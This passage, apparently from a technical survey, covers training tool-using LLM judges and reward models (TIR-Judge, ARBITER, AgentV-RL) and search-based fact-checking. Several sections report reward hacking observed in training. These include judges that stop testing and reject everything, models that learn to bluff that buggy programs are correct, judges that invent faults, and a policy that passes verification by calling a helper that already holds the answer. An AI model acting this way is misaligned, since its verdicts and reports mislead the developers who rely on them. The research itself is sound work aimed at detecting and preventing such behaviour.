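Adding, gating and ranking rewards all rely on correct checks, and a small model can judge worse when it first gets a tool. Qwen3-8B, scoring responses one at a time without tools, was 55.9% accurate on IFBench, the set of pairs with explicit constraints from the RewardAgent experiments. When Xu and colleagues let it run Python, its accuracy fell to 27.1%. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 50%, because a tie counts as half.

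Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak coding. The untrained model's rate of syntax errors was 4.95% and its rate of format errors 0.97%. If those rates held on IFBench, broken code explains only a little of the drop, and most of it came from scripts that ran but tested the wrong thing, or from misread output. The tool did help on some tasks, such as judging pairs of maths solutions, where it raised the same model's accuracy from 64.2% to 72.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained on some tests and lost on others. Some of the losses occurred because it sometimes kept calling the interpreter until it hit the limit and never finished its verdict properly.

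TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues developed at Google and Emory University, learns to use the interpreter through reinforcement learning. Unlike Themis, which imitated recorded tool calls, TIR-Judge tries its own checks, and training reinforces those that lead to the right verdict. The developer has to know which response is better but doesn't have to show the model how to check.

### A letter with at least 40 Os

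One test prompt is a request for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. Response A meets all of these requirements. Response B has enough Os, but "remember" and most of "Oast" are in lower case.

Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counts the Os line by line. It finds one in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. It adds up its counts for response A and gets 23, although they come to 26. It gets 20 for response B. It concludes that both responses fail, then chooses B for having more Os, even though its own total for B is lower.

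The trained judge writes a few lines of Python that count the capital Os in each response and compare the response with an all-capitals copy of itself. Response A has 58 capital Os and is entirely in capitals, while B has 60 but is not entirely in capitals, so the judge chooses A.

### The training data and the loop

The training set has 26,361 examples. About 8,000 concern maths, 6,500 code, 3,600 other reasoning and 3,300 precise instructions. The remaining 5,000 concern general helpfulness and safety, where there is usually nothing to compute. People labelled some of the response pairs, and programs labelled others by checking responses from Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers removed training prompts that overlapped with the test sets.

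The judge has to learn three formats, so the training set contains 12,450 pointwise examples, 12,450 pairwise examples and 1,461 listwise examples. A pointwise example still needs two responses, because the judge scores each separately from 1 to 10 and is correct only if the better one gets the higher score. A listwise example has one good response and three to five bad ones.

The judge is the policy being trained, and it generates eight rollouts for each example. In each rollout, it alternates between reasoning and running Python, with a limit of three Python calls. Each program runs independently, so variables don't carry over from one to the next. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message, which saves space. The rollout ends with a score or a choice, enclosed in fixed tags so that software can read it.

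The update uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards a group if all its verdicts are right or all are wrong.

When Xu and colleagues trained the judge only on chat or only on reasoning, it did poorly on other tasks. They suggest that these training sets had too few prompts that call for a tool.

### Keeping tool output out of the loss

GRPO normally makes every token in a successful rollout more likely. In the letter example, those tokens would include "58" and "True", which are Python's output. Training on them would teach the judge to reproduce the results of particular scripts, but it needs to learn which script to write.

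The solution is to mask the output. Leaving aside the clipping and the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the judge's update follows the gradient of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log J(s_{i,t}\mid x, Y, s_{i,<t})$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage, and $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the judge wrote the token and 0 if the interpreter did. The output stays in the text that the judge reads. As *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on training models to query databases, explains, later steps have to be able to use what the tool returned. Only the instruction to predict it disappears.

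Xu and colleagues don't test the judge without masking, so the best evidence of masking's effect comes from *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly with masking and 34.3% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with masking and 26.2% without it. The effect on a code-running judge may well be smaller, since a few printed numbers take up much less of a rollout than several retrieved passages.

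Themis did gain accuracy by learning to predict its tools' results, but it may have done so by memorising some of them.

### A reward with three values

The reward has three parts, each 0 or 1. $R_c$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label. $R_f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. $R_t$ is 1 if every program ran without an error and the judge stayed within three calls. Xu and colleagues combine them as

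$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\;\mathbb{I}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the letter prompt, three possible rollouts would earn:

- The judge chooses A after one clean program, with its verdict in the right tags: $1 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 1$.
- The judge chooses A, but one of its programs crashed: $1 \times (0.1 + 0) = 0.1$.
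- The judge chooses B, with flawless code and formatting: $0 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = 0$.

The effect of the 0.1 reward for a correct verdict with a crash depends on the rest of the group. Suppose three of eight rollouts earn 1, two earn 0.1 and three earn 0. Their advantages are +1.29, −0.64 and −0.86, so training discourages a correct verdict with a crash about three-quarters as strongly as a wrong verdict. Early in training, there may be no rollouts that earn 1. If two earn 0.1 and six earn 0, the two get +1.73 and the rest −0.58, the same advantages as if the two had earned 1. The judge can therefore learn to give correct verdicts before it learns to write code that doesn't crash.

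A judge loses 90% of the reward if its first program contains a mistake, even if it then reads the error and fixes the program. This is a drawback because it favours code that works the first time over the ability to debug.

Under this formula, tidy code earns nothing unless the verdict is right. Xu and colleagues also tried adding the parts together. For the two versions of the 4-billion-parameter judge, this lowered pairwise accuracy on their main benchmark from 76.3% to 71.6% and from 71.3% to 65.6%. They call the sum slightly worse, but a drop of about five points is substantial for a one-line change to the reward.

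The reward doesn't measure whether the code was useful. In pairwise judging, a judge that runs irrelevant code and then guesses will still earn a reward of 1 about half the time. A judge that runs a relevant test should be right more often, so training favours it on average. However, *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) found that rewarding only the verdict could make a code judge nearly stop testing, and it rewards checkable evidence instead.

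### When the judge should leave the tool alone

For the helpfulness and safety prompts, $R_f$ is 1 only if the output is well formed and the judge ran no code. A correct verdict on whether a reply is harmful therefore receives a reward of 1 if the judge did not use the interpreter and 0.1 if it did. This discourages unsuitable checks, such as the fact-checking of dangerous answers that misled Findeis and colleagues' evaluation agent.

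The rule is crude because it depends on the prompt's category. For example, someone asking for advice might want exactly five suggestions, and a judge that counted them with Python would lose most of its reward.

It is also unclear how far the judge decides for itself whether to use code. The paper includes a second set of instructions, for judging whether responses are correct and harmless, that never mentions Python. If the researchers used these instructions for chat and safety prompts, they made part of that decision for it. A developer would then have to sort prompts the same way before using the judge, much as RewardAgent's router does.

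### Learning from Gemini or from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so a model that writes poor tests has few good attempts to learn from. Fine-tuning it on examples first can give it a head start. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained small models to solve problems with several tools. After fine-tuning, its models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters began reinforcement learning with validation scores of about 0.375 and 0.29, while a model that had skipped fine-tuning began below 0.15.

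TIR-Judge-Distill gets its examples from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges the training prompts with a code interpreter. The researchers keep about 10,000 records with the correct verdict. They fine-tune Qwen3 on these, masking the interpreter's output as before, and then apply reinforcement learning.

TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher, and starts with reinforcement learning on the original Qwen3 model. It then repeats a cycle:

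1. The trained judge makes four rollouts for each prompt.
2. The researchers discard those with a wrong verdict, a format error or a crash. From the rest they keep one per prompt, the one with the fewest tool calls, or the shortest if there is a tie.
3. They fine-tune the original model on the selected rollouts.
4. They apply reinforcement learning to the result and keep the version that does best on held-out examples.

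Each of the two rounds of this cycle improved accuracy. Fine-tuning on selected rollouts without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. The preference for short rollouts makes the finished judge faster than comparable judges that reason only in text, even though it has to wait for an interpreter.

At 8 billion parameters, Zero scored higher than Distill in pairwise judging on the main benchmark (75.7% against 73.0%) but lower on IFBench (68.9% against 74.3%). It is surprising that a small model did this well by learning from itself rather than from Gemini, but some of Zero's success may come from longer training, since it had 23 hours of reinforcement learning and Distill had 8.5. In total, Zero took 29 hours on eight H100 processors and cost about $690. Distill took 11 hours and cost about $340, including $130 for Gemini.

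Xu and colleagues recommend Distill when the teacher is clearly better than the student, and Zero when no better model exists or when a developer can't send data to an outside company.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs

The main benchmark, PPE Correctness, contains pairs of responses to questions from five tests, which cover general knowledge, science, maths, programming and following precise instructions. CodeJudgeBench tests judges on programming. All the judges in the table have 8 billion parameters.

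| Judge | PPE, pointwise | PPE, pairwise | IFBench, pointwise | IFBench, pairwise | CodeJudgeBench, pointwise | CodeJudgeBench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no tools | 61.1 | 65.5 | 55.9 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 with Python, untrained | 56.7 | 65.7 | 27.1 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.0 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 74.3 | 61.9 | 70.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 70.3 | 75.7 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 69.3 |

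Using the tool lowered the judge's scores on all three benchmarks before training and raised them afterward. TIR-Judge also beat a version of RewardAgent rebuilt on Qwen3, which scored 65.6 on PPE and 67.0 on IFBench in pairwise judging. TIR-Judge scored 75.7 on PPE, about the same as RRM-32B (75.3), a judge four times its size that reasons without tools. But RRM-32B leads by seven points on CodeJudgeBench.

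The improvement on PPE is uneven. Compared with Qwen3 without tools, Zero's pairwise accuracy rose by 22.4 points on precise instructions, 13.8 on maths and 11.0 on programming, but by only 2.8 on general knowledge and 1.2 on science. Python is most useful for the first three, and the training set also contains many similar examples. The gain on IFBench is stronger evidence that the skill transfers, because many of its constraints can't be checked with code.

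The trained judges show little sign of length bias. Zero's accuracy was 77.7% when the better response was the longer one and 78.0% when it was the shorter one. Reversing the order of the two responses changed its accuracy on RM-Bench by 2.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the untrained model with Python. More of its verdicts may have changed than this difference suggests, because newly correct verdicts offset newly wrong ones.

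Xu and colleagues used RewardBench 2 for listwise judging. The last row of the table repeats the scores of the leading preference reward model in the benchmark's original comparison.

| Judge | Precise instructions | Maths | Facts | Relevance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge-Zero (8B) | 45.6 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 89.5 | 82.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill (8B) | 58.1 | 72.7 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
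| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Skywork preference reward model (8B) | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 |

The paper emphasises that Zero's average of 73.4 is 96% of Claude Opus 4's 76.5. That is impressive for a model of its size, but the Skywork model is just as small, has no tools, and beats Zero on everything except maths. Zero's weakness on facts is understandable because TIR-Judge can't search the web. Its weakness on precise instructions is harder to explain, because checking whether a response follows them should be what a judge with Python does best. It may have had too little training on this, since only 263 of the listwise training examples concerned instructions.

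### Did the tool help, or only the training?

Comparing TIR-Judge to Qwen3 without tools is a poor way to measure the tool's value, because TIR-Judge was also trained on 26,000 examples. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with Python was consistently more accurate on reasoning and precise instructions, but the text-only judge was slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

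This is the paper's best evidence that running code adds to the benefit of training a judge, although the results appear only in a chart, without exact figures. The small loss on chat and safety probably didn't come from running irrelevant scripts, because the reward had already discouraged code on such prompts. Learning to write tests may instead have taken up training that the text-only judge could use for other skills.

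The trained judge also still writes faulty scripts. In one case, the prompt asks for exactly 150 words in a numbered list, with each item starting with a capital letter. The response has seven items, each with its opening words in bold. The judge's script looks for a number followed directly by a capital letter, but the asterisks that mark bold text come in between, so it finds no items. The judge gives the response 1 out of 10. A low score was fair because the response has the wrong number of words, but the seven items are easy to count without a script. Xu and colleagues describe other cases in which the judge used undefined variables or treated the braces in "{keyword}" as part of the word it had to find.

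### Choosing the best of several answers

A judge can be accurate on fixed pairs and still be poor at picking a policy's best answer. Xu and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, using 16 samples per problem on the AIME maths competitions. For pairwise judging they ran a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each comparison advances. The table compares some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero with those for RRM-7B, a text-only judge of similar size also used in a tournament. BigCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests following precise instructions.

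| Policy and test | Single answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge, pairwise | TIR-Judge, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 25.0 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, IFEval | 82.4 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 88.0 | 84.8 |

The judge helps most when the policy is often wrong but occasionally right. The large gap in the first row, 43.3% against 26.7%, is a difference of only five problems (13 against eight), because AIME has 30. BigCodeBench, with 1,139 problems, gives firmer evidence. In the second row, taking the most common answer worked better than the tournament.

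The pointwise scores did much worse on the first row. A scale from 1 to 10 leaves many responses tied at the top, and the researchers broke ties by majority vote, which doesn't help when most of the answers are wrong. This weakness matters for reinforcement learning because a score for each rollout is the most convenient reward.

Zhang and colleagues' maths verifier avoids most ties by using the probability it assigns to the word "True" as its score. After fine-tuning the verifier, they trained it with GRPO on 50,000 examples. Their reward was simpler, with +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one, and nothing for format or tidy code. When choosing among 128 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the verifier got 16 right (53.3%), compared with 11 (36.7%) for the same 4-billion-parameter model reasoning in text.

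Xu and colleagues left training a policy with TIR-Judge for future work. Such a policy could learn to avoid bold text in lists, which would do little harm, or it could learn to write responses that pass a badly written script without meeting the request. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes how to use a trained judge to train agents that operate graphical interfaces. It freezes the judge's weights after training and turns each verdict into a reward of 1 or 0 for the agent's rollout.

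## Training a judge to prove its objections

A judge rewarded for correct verdicts can earn some of that reward by guessing. In pairwise judging, a random guess is right half the time. If the judge passes or fails one response at a time and most of the training responses are bad, it can be right most of the time by failing every response.

*Beyond the Verdict*, published in October 2026, describes a judge drifting towards this shortcut. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Amazon trained a model to review solutions to competitive programming problems, using a training set of 20,000 programs, 85% of them wrong. In a diagnostic run, they rewarded the model only for agreeing with the official verdict. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate validation set stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to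 below one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. Rejecting every program without reading it would be correct for about 85% of the training set, and the model was evidently getting closer to doing that.

If half the programs were right and half wrong, that guess would be correct only 50% of the time. The judge could still reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, though, and this happens fairly often because there are only two verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared judges' critiques of response pairs with critiques that people had written. It found a flawed critique behind a correct choice 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. When models solved maths problems, flawed reasoning hardly ever led to the right answer, since there are so many possible wrong ones. To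 address this problem with verdicts, *Beyond the Verdict* rewards the judge for finding an input that makes the program fail, which is similarly hard to do by luck.

### ARBITER's sandbox and the private check

ARBITER, the judge trained with this reward, has 35 billion parameters and started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It receives a problem statement and one program, and it can make up to 30 calls to Python or the command line in a sandbox. One way to use them is to write a slow but simple solution, generate thousands of small random inputs, and look for one on which the two programs disagree. ARBITER ends the session by submitting:

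- a verdict, which is either "Accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that runs out of time;
- a diagnosis, which explains the fault in words;
- an input generator, a short Python program that prints one input on which the reviewed program should fail.

Three lines of Python can print an input of 200,000 lines, which would be far too long for the model to write out itself.

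ARBITER doesn't see either of the checks that follow. The contest's hidden tests determine the program's official verdict. Separately, a checker runs the generator, confirms that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement, and gives it to both the program and a reference solution. The counterexample succeeds if the input is legal and the program crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or prints a wrong answer. The input must be legal because even a correct program may crash on one that the problem rules out, such as a list with a negative length. ARBITER has no access to the reference solution, so it must work out the right output itself.

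### One wrong program and its reward

A program for one problem from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) must calculate how many wins fit into a time limit when the durations repeat in a fixed order. The program wrongly takes the later wins shortest first. ARBITER's counterexample has durations of 7, 10 and 2 and a time limit of 34. In the fixed order, reaching the third win takes 36, so the right answer is two. The program calculates 28 and prints three.

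ARBITER reviewed this program after training, but the same submission during training would have earned:

| Result of the private check | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong, as the verdict says | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The input generator runs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The program prints three and the reference solution prints two | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The failure is a wrong answer, and the verdict names that type | 0.05 | 1.00 |

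If all three costs had been equal, taking the cheapest first would have made no difference. The program would probably have printed the right answer, and the reward would have stopped at 0.20.

Suppose that ARBITER samples 16 rollouts on this program, its usual group size. Five wrongly accept the program, ten reject it but cite a legal input that it handles correctly, and one rejects it with a failing input. These rollouts get rewards of 0, 0.20 and 1.00 respectively, and the group mean is 0.19. ARBITER's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.19, +0.01 and +0.81. If the reward depended only on the verdict, all eleven rejections would get +0.31, whether or not they included a failing input.

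The judge gets no reward for the diagnosis, but loses 0.05 if it runs past 1,000 tokens. To test whether a working counterexample indicates a correct diagnosis, three competitive programmers graded 400 diagnoses and found 83% of them correct. Excluding programs that didn't compile, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses that came with one and for 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore good evidence that the diagnosis is correct, without anyone having to grade the text.

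### Why a failed search proves little

For a correct program, ARBITER earns the full 1.00 just by answering "Accepted". One legal input that breaks a program is enough to prove it wrong, but a proof of correctness would have to cover every possible input, so ARBITER can't submit one. If the judge searches for a failing input and finds none, the program may be correct or the judge may have missed one.

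The official tests have the same limitation. One program passed all of them even though it contained a loop whose number of steps grows with the square of the number of identical cows. ARBITER's generator produced an input in which all 200,000 cows were identical, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. During training, a counterexample that overturns an official acceptance adds 0.10 to the judge's reward, so that the judge gains more by finding a real fault than by agreeing with the tests.

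The asymmetry also affects what ARBITER should do when its search comes up empty. Suppose that it has a legal input that doesn't break the program, and that the program is correct with probability $q$. Accepting earns $q$ on average. If wrongly rejecting a correct program earns nothing, rejecting earns $0.20(1-q)$. Accepting pays more when

$$q > 0.20\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

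The reward therefore favours accepting a program that is probably wrong, as long as the judge can't break it. A penalty $\lambda$ for each false positive, meaning a wrong program that the judge accepts, raises the bar to

$$q > \frac{0.20+\lambda}{1.20+\lambda}$$

which is 0.41 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

The researchers compared training runs with a penalty of 0.5 and with no penalty, stopping both at the same point. On hard USACO problems, the penalty raised precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct, from 77.78% to 80.98%. It lowered recall, the share of correct programs that the judge accepted, from 76.67% to 62.86%. The test had 210 correct programs, so the judge trained with the penalty accepted about 15 fewer incorrect programs and 29 fewer correct ones. The final ARBITER has no penalty, which suits a judge that chooses among finished programs. A developer training a policy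 may worry more about false acceptances, because the policy can learn to write incorrect programs that the judge accepts.

ARBITER's reward can at least compare "Accepted" with the hidden tests. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when the reward pays for that verdict unchecked. Their model earns $b$ whenever it calls a program correct, and $r$ when it calls a program buggy and its counterexample works. On a buggy program, calling it correct is a bluff that always pays $b$. If the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, trying to find one pays $pr$ on average, so trying beats bluffing when

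$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

In practice the ratio needs some margin, because updates on correct programs also make the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small code models once at each of several ratios. At 0.95, both models called nearly every buggy program correct by the end of training. At 2, both still identified the bugs and accepted about as many correct programs as before. At 3, the reward for objecting was so high that the models learned to object to correct programs, accepting only 45% and 52% of them, down from 80% and 74%.

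Another experiment isolated the effect of checking by rewarding objections at random in some runs, with the same average reward as the checker gave at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine randomly rewarded runs ended in bluffing, while five of the checked runs recovered. The checked models got better at proving their objections, until trying to prove one brought more reward than bluffing. Most of these runs used small logic puzzles, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a judge like ARBITER.

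### How much ARBITER improved

The researchers tested counterexamples on 2,125 wrong programs from two benchmarks. They measured verdict accuracy on the 900 programs of USACO-Judge, their own benchmark of contest solutions written by people and language models. One third of these programs are correct.

| Version of the model | Counterexample success | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16.10 | 65.11 |
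| With the sandbox, before training | 40.61 | 71.41 |
| ARBITER | 62.67 | 87.41 |

Rejecting every program would give 66.7% verdict accuracy, and the untrained model with a sandbox did only slightly better. After training, it attempted a counterexample for more of the wrong programs (92% on hard USACO problems, up from 70%), and its legal inputs broke the program more often (87%, up from 73%). ARBITER did less well on 1,046 programs from another site that had passed the standard tests before a user found a fault. It broke 50.66% of these, up from 31.47%.

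GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 81.51% of the wrong programs without any tools, so the largest models remain better at finding them. But ARBITER's output costs about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5, a big difference for a judge that has to check every rollout.

The evidence for the reward itself is less clear than the table suggests, because the verdict-only run used a different set of hard programs and its 56% to 58% can't be compared with 87.41%. The fall in tool use during the verdict-only run is stronger evidence, since it shows that rewarding only the verdict discouraged the judge from using tools.

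ARBITER also works for choosing among candidate programs. Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Choosing at random solved 66.2% of the problems, choosing with one ARBITER review per program solved 82.6%, and a perfect selector would have solved 86.3%.

The written diagnosis helped models revise programs more than the counterexample did. Models that saw ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis scored higher than those that saw its verdict and input generator in ten of twelve comparisons. The researchers also ran a case study on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which had six problems worth 100 points each and allowed 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 50 programs for each problem or part of one, then revised them using ARBITER's feedback. Its expected score rose from 240.49 to 356.91 after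 one round of revision. After four rounds it reached 385.46, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12.

With feedback from the official judging system instead, the expected score reached 334.6. Feedback quality wasn't the only difference between the two versions. Each official result uses up a submission, so the version with official feedback could start only ten programs per problem and submit each up to five times. ARBITER's reviews use no submissions, which is an advantage in a contest. The two versions also used different amounts of computing.

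### AgentV-RL checks in both directions

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded only the verdict when they trained AgentV-RL (April 2026), the maths verifier that follows a thorough procedure, planning its checks and running Python.

The forward pass checks whether each step of a solution follows from the one before. In an example from the published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a solution gives the number of ways to choose three numbers from 34 as 5,884. A judge without tools repeated the wrong figure and passed the solution. AgentV-RL ran the calculation in Python, got 5,984, and rejected the solution.

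In the backward pass, the judge starts from the final answer and works out what must be true for it to hold. In another example, a solution multiplies two polynomials with unknown coefficients $a$ and $b$, and concludes that $a + b = 5/2$. The judge traces this back to the multiplication, has Python expand the product, and finds two wrong coefficients. It then detects that the solution's value of $b$ contradicts one of the solution's equations. When the judge reviews a solution for revision, both passes must approve it. For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues average the two passes' scores.

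The table shows how often each judge picked a correct solution out of 128. Gaokao is the Chinese university entrance exam, and GSM8K consists of grade-school problems.

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preference reward model (8B) | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM preference reward model (70B) | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B), scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
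| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL (4B) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise AgentV-RL's 25.2-point lead over the Skywork model on MATH500. But the untrained Qwen3-4B already led Skywork by 18.6 points, so most of that gap comes from using a model that reasons before it scores. The model trained for maths to score each step did better than AgentV-RL on GSM8K.

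Python accounted for less than half of AgentV-RL's gain over the untrained model when there were 128 solutions to choose from, and its contribution varied when there were fewer. On MATH500, it added 0.6 points with 32 solutions and 0.2 points (one problem) with 64. On the Gaokao questions, it added 2.6 points with 32 solutions and 0.5 with 64.

Using both passes worked better than using either alone, but it also produced twice as much text, about 8,300 tokens compared with 4,100 for the forward pass. Averaging several checks of the same solution also improves accuracy, so part of the benefit may come from checking twice rather than from checking backwards.

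AgentV-RL kept checking under a verdict-only reward, whereas the model in ARBITER's diagnostic run stopped. Fine-tuning the model on recorded checks first may have helped, as may the fixed prompts that take it through the plan, the checks and the verdict. Questions that the solver always got right or always got wrong were also left out, which reduces the reward for always giving the same verdict. Even so, AgentV-RL had made no Python call in at least half of the cases where its verdict was wrong.

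The judge also gets the same reward for an invented error as for a real one, as long as the solution is wrong. The best evidence that AgentV-RL's objections are mostly real is that they help to correct solutions. After one round of its feedback, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Gaokao questions rose from about 37% to 75.6%, compared with 64.9% after feedback from the untrained Qwen3-4B.

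### Other objections that can be checked

ARBITER's reward needs objections precise enough to test, and a test more reliable than the judge. Ordinary software testing meets both conditions. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) rewards a model for writing a test that a reference program passes and a paired faulty program fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes similar rewards for fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to find failures. If an input that ought to be harmless crashes the program, the crash shows that something is wrong, even without a reference solution.

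Many written constraints work the same way, since one broken rule is enough to reject an answer. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that failing such checks is more reliable evidence than passing them. Every answer that failed a public programming test or a logic puzzle's constraints was wrong, because any correct answer must pass these checks. But depending on the benchmark, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the tests were also wrong, as were 73% to 78% of the puzzle answers that passed. A language model looking for errors in olympiad answers was right in at least 95.8% of its rejections, but it caught only about one wrong answer in ten. The researchers therefore trained a policy to avoid rejected answers without rewarding it for the ones that passed. On average, it solved 52.9% of problems at least once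 in 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% under ordinary GRPO.

Mathematical proofs are harder because there is usually no program to run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that a judge rewarded for giving a proof the right score could invent faults. If an expert gave a proof half marks for a missing case, the judge could also give half marks, complain about an imaginary division by zero, and collect the full reward. They trained a second judge to assess the objections and multiplied the rewards:

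$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ requires the right layout, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures closeness to the expert's score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second judge's rating of the objections. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the second judge supplied both the reward and the rating. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a firmer basis, because a language model compares the judge's objections with errors that experts marked in the same proof.

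Assessing an objection seems easier than assessing a whole proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on both tasks, using research-level problems. The model ranked a random bad item above a random good one with probability 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single stated errors, where guessing gives 0.5. Their system, OSVerify, therefore proposes many possible errors and examines each one separately. On a set of competition proofs, when allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones, it filtered out 70.4% of the invalid ones, compared with 38.4% for repeated votes on the whole proof. Training the model that examines the errors raised OSVerify's share to 89.6%. That model's approval of an objection is still an opinion, though, not a test like running a program.

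Unlike a counterexample search, formal verification can prove that a program meets a written specification for every input, but the specification may omit what the user wanted. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a policy earned the full reward by calling a helper function that already contained the answer.

Objections about taste can't be tested this way, because no experiment can show that an essay is dull. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for choosing the right response by a score for how well the judge's reasons match those that people gave. This discourages the judge from making up reasons, but it rewards agreement with people rather than proof.

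## Rewarding factual accuracy with search

To check a date in a biography, a judge has to find a source that gives the right date and read it correctly, whereas a single failing input is enough to prove a program wrong. A long answer may contain dozens of dates, names and figures, so the developer also has to decide how to combine the checks into one reward.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

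Most automatic fact-checkers work in four steps. Suppose a response about Marie Curie includes the sentence "She shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband and won the chemistry prize eight years later."

1. A language model splits the response into single claims, here one for each prize.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. The second becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911".
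3. A search engine or document index returns passages related to the claim.
4. A language model reads the passages and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.

If the checker supports $S$ of $T$ claims, the response's precision is $S/T$. The remaining share is its hallucination rate.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares three well-known checkers of this kind. FActScore was designed for biographies. SAFE covers other subjects and has separate steps for rewriting claims and discarding irrelevant ones. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, and it replaces the rewriting step by reading the neighbouring sentences during extraction. Even the extraction is unstable. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced the same list of claims for fewer than half of them.

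The procedure is slow because the work grows with the number of claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) timed VeriScore at 235 seconds per response when its steps ran one after another, with about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens. Running the steps in parallel cut the time to 11 seconds but left the number of searches and tokens almost unchanged. With 16 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, each policy update would need about 4,200 searches and 43 million input tokens.

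Most of the time needed to fact-check a response goes to extracting and judging its claims. In *VeriFastScore* (2025), the original VeriScore spent 83 seconds per response on this and 21 on retrieval. A model fine-tuned to extract and judge claims together cut the 83 seconds to 9.5. Much of the searching is also repeated. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that earlier checkers retrieved for a response were duplicates. Its own checker groups related claims, searches only for groups where its confidence is low, and keeps short notes on the results. It averaged 3.1 searches per response, compared with 15.6 for the older system that searched least.

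### Graded rewards and their side effects

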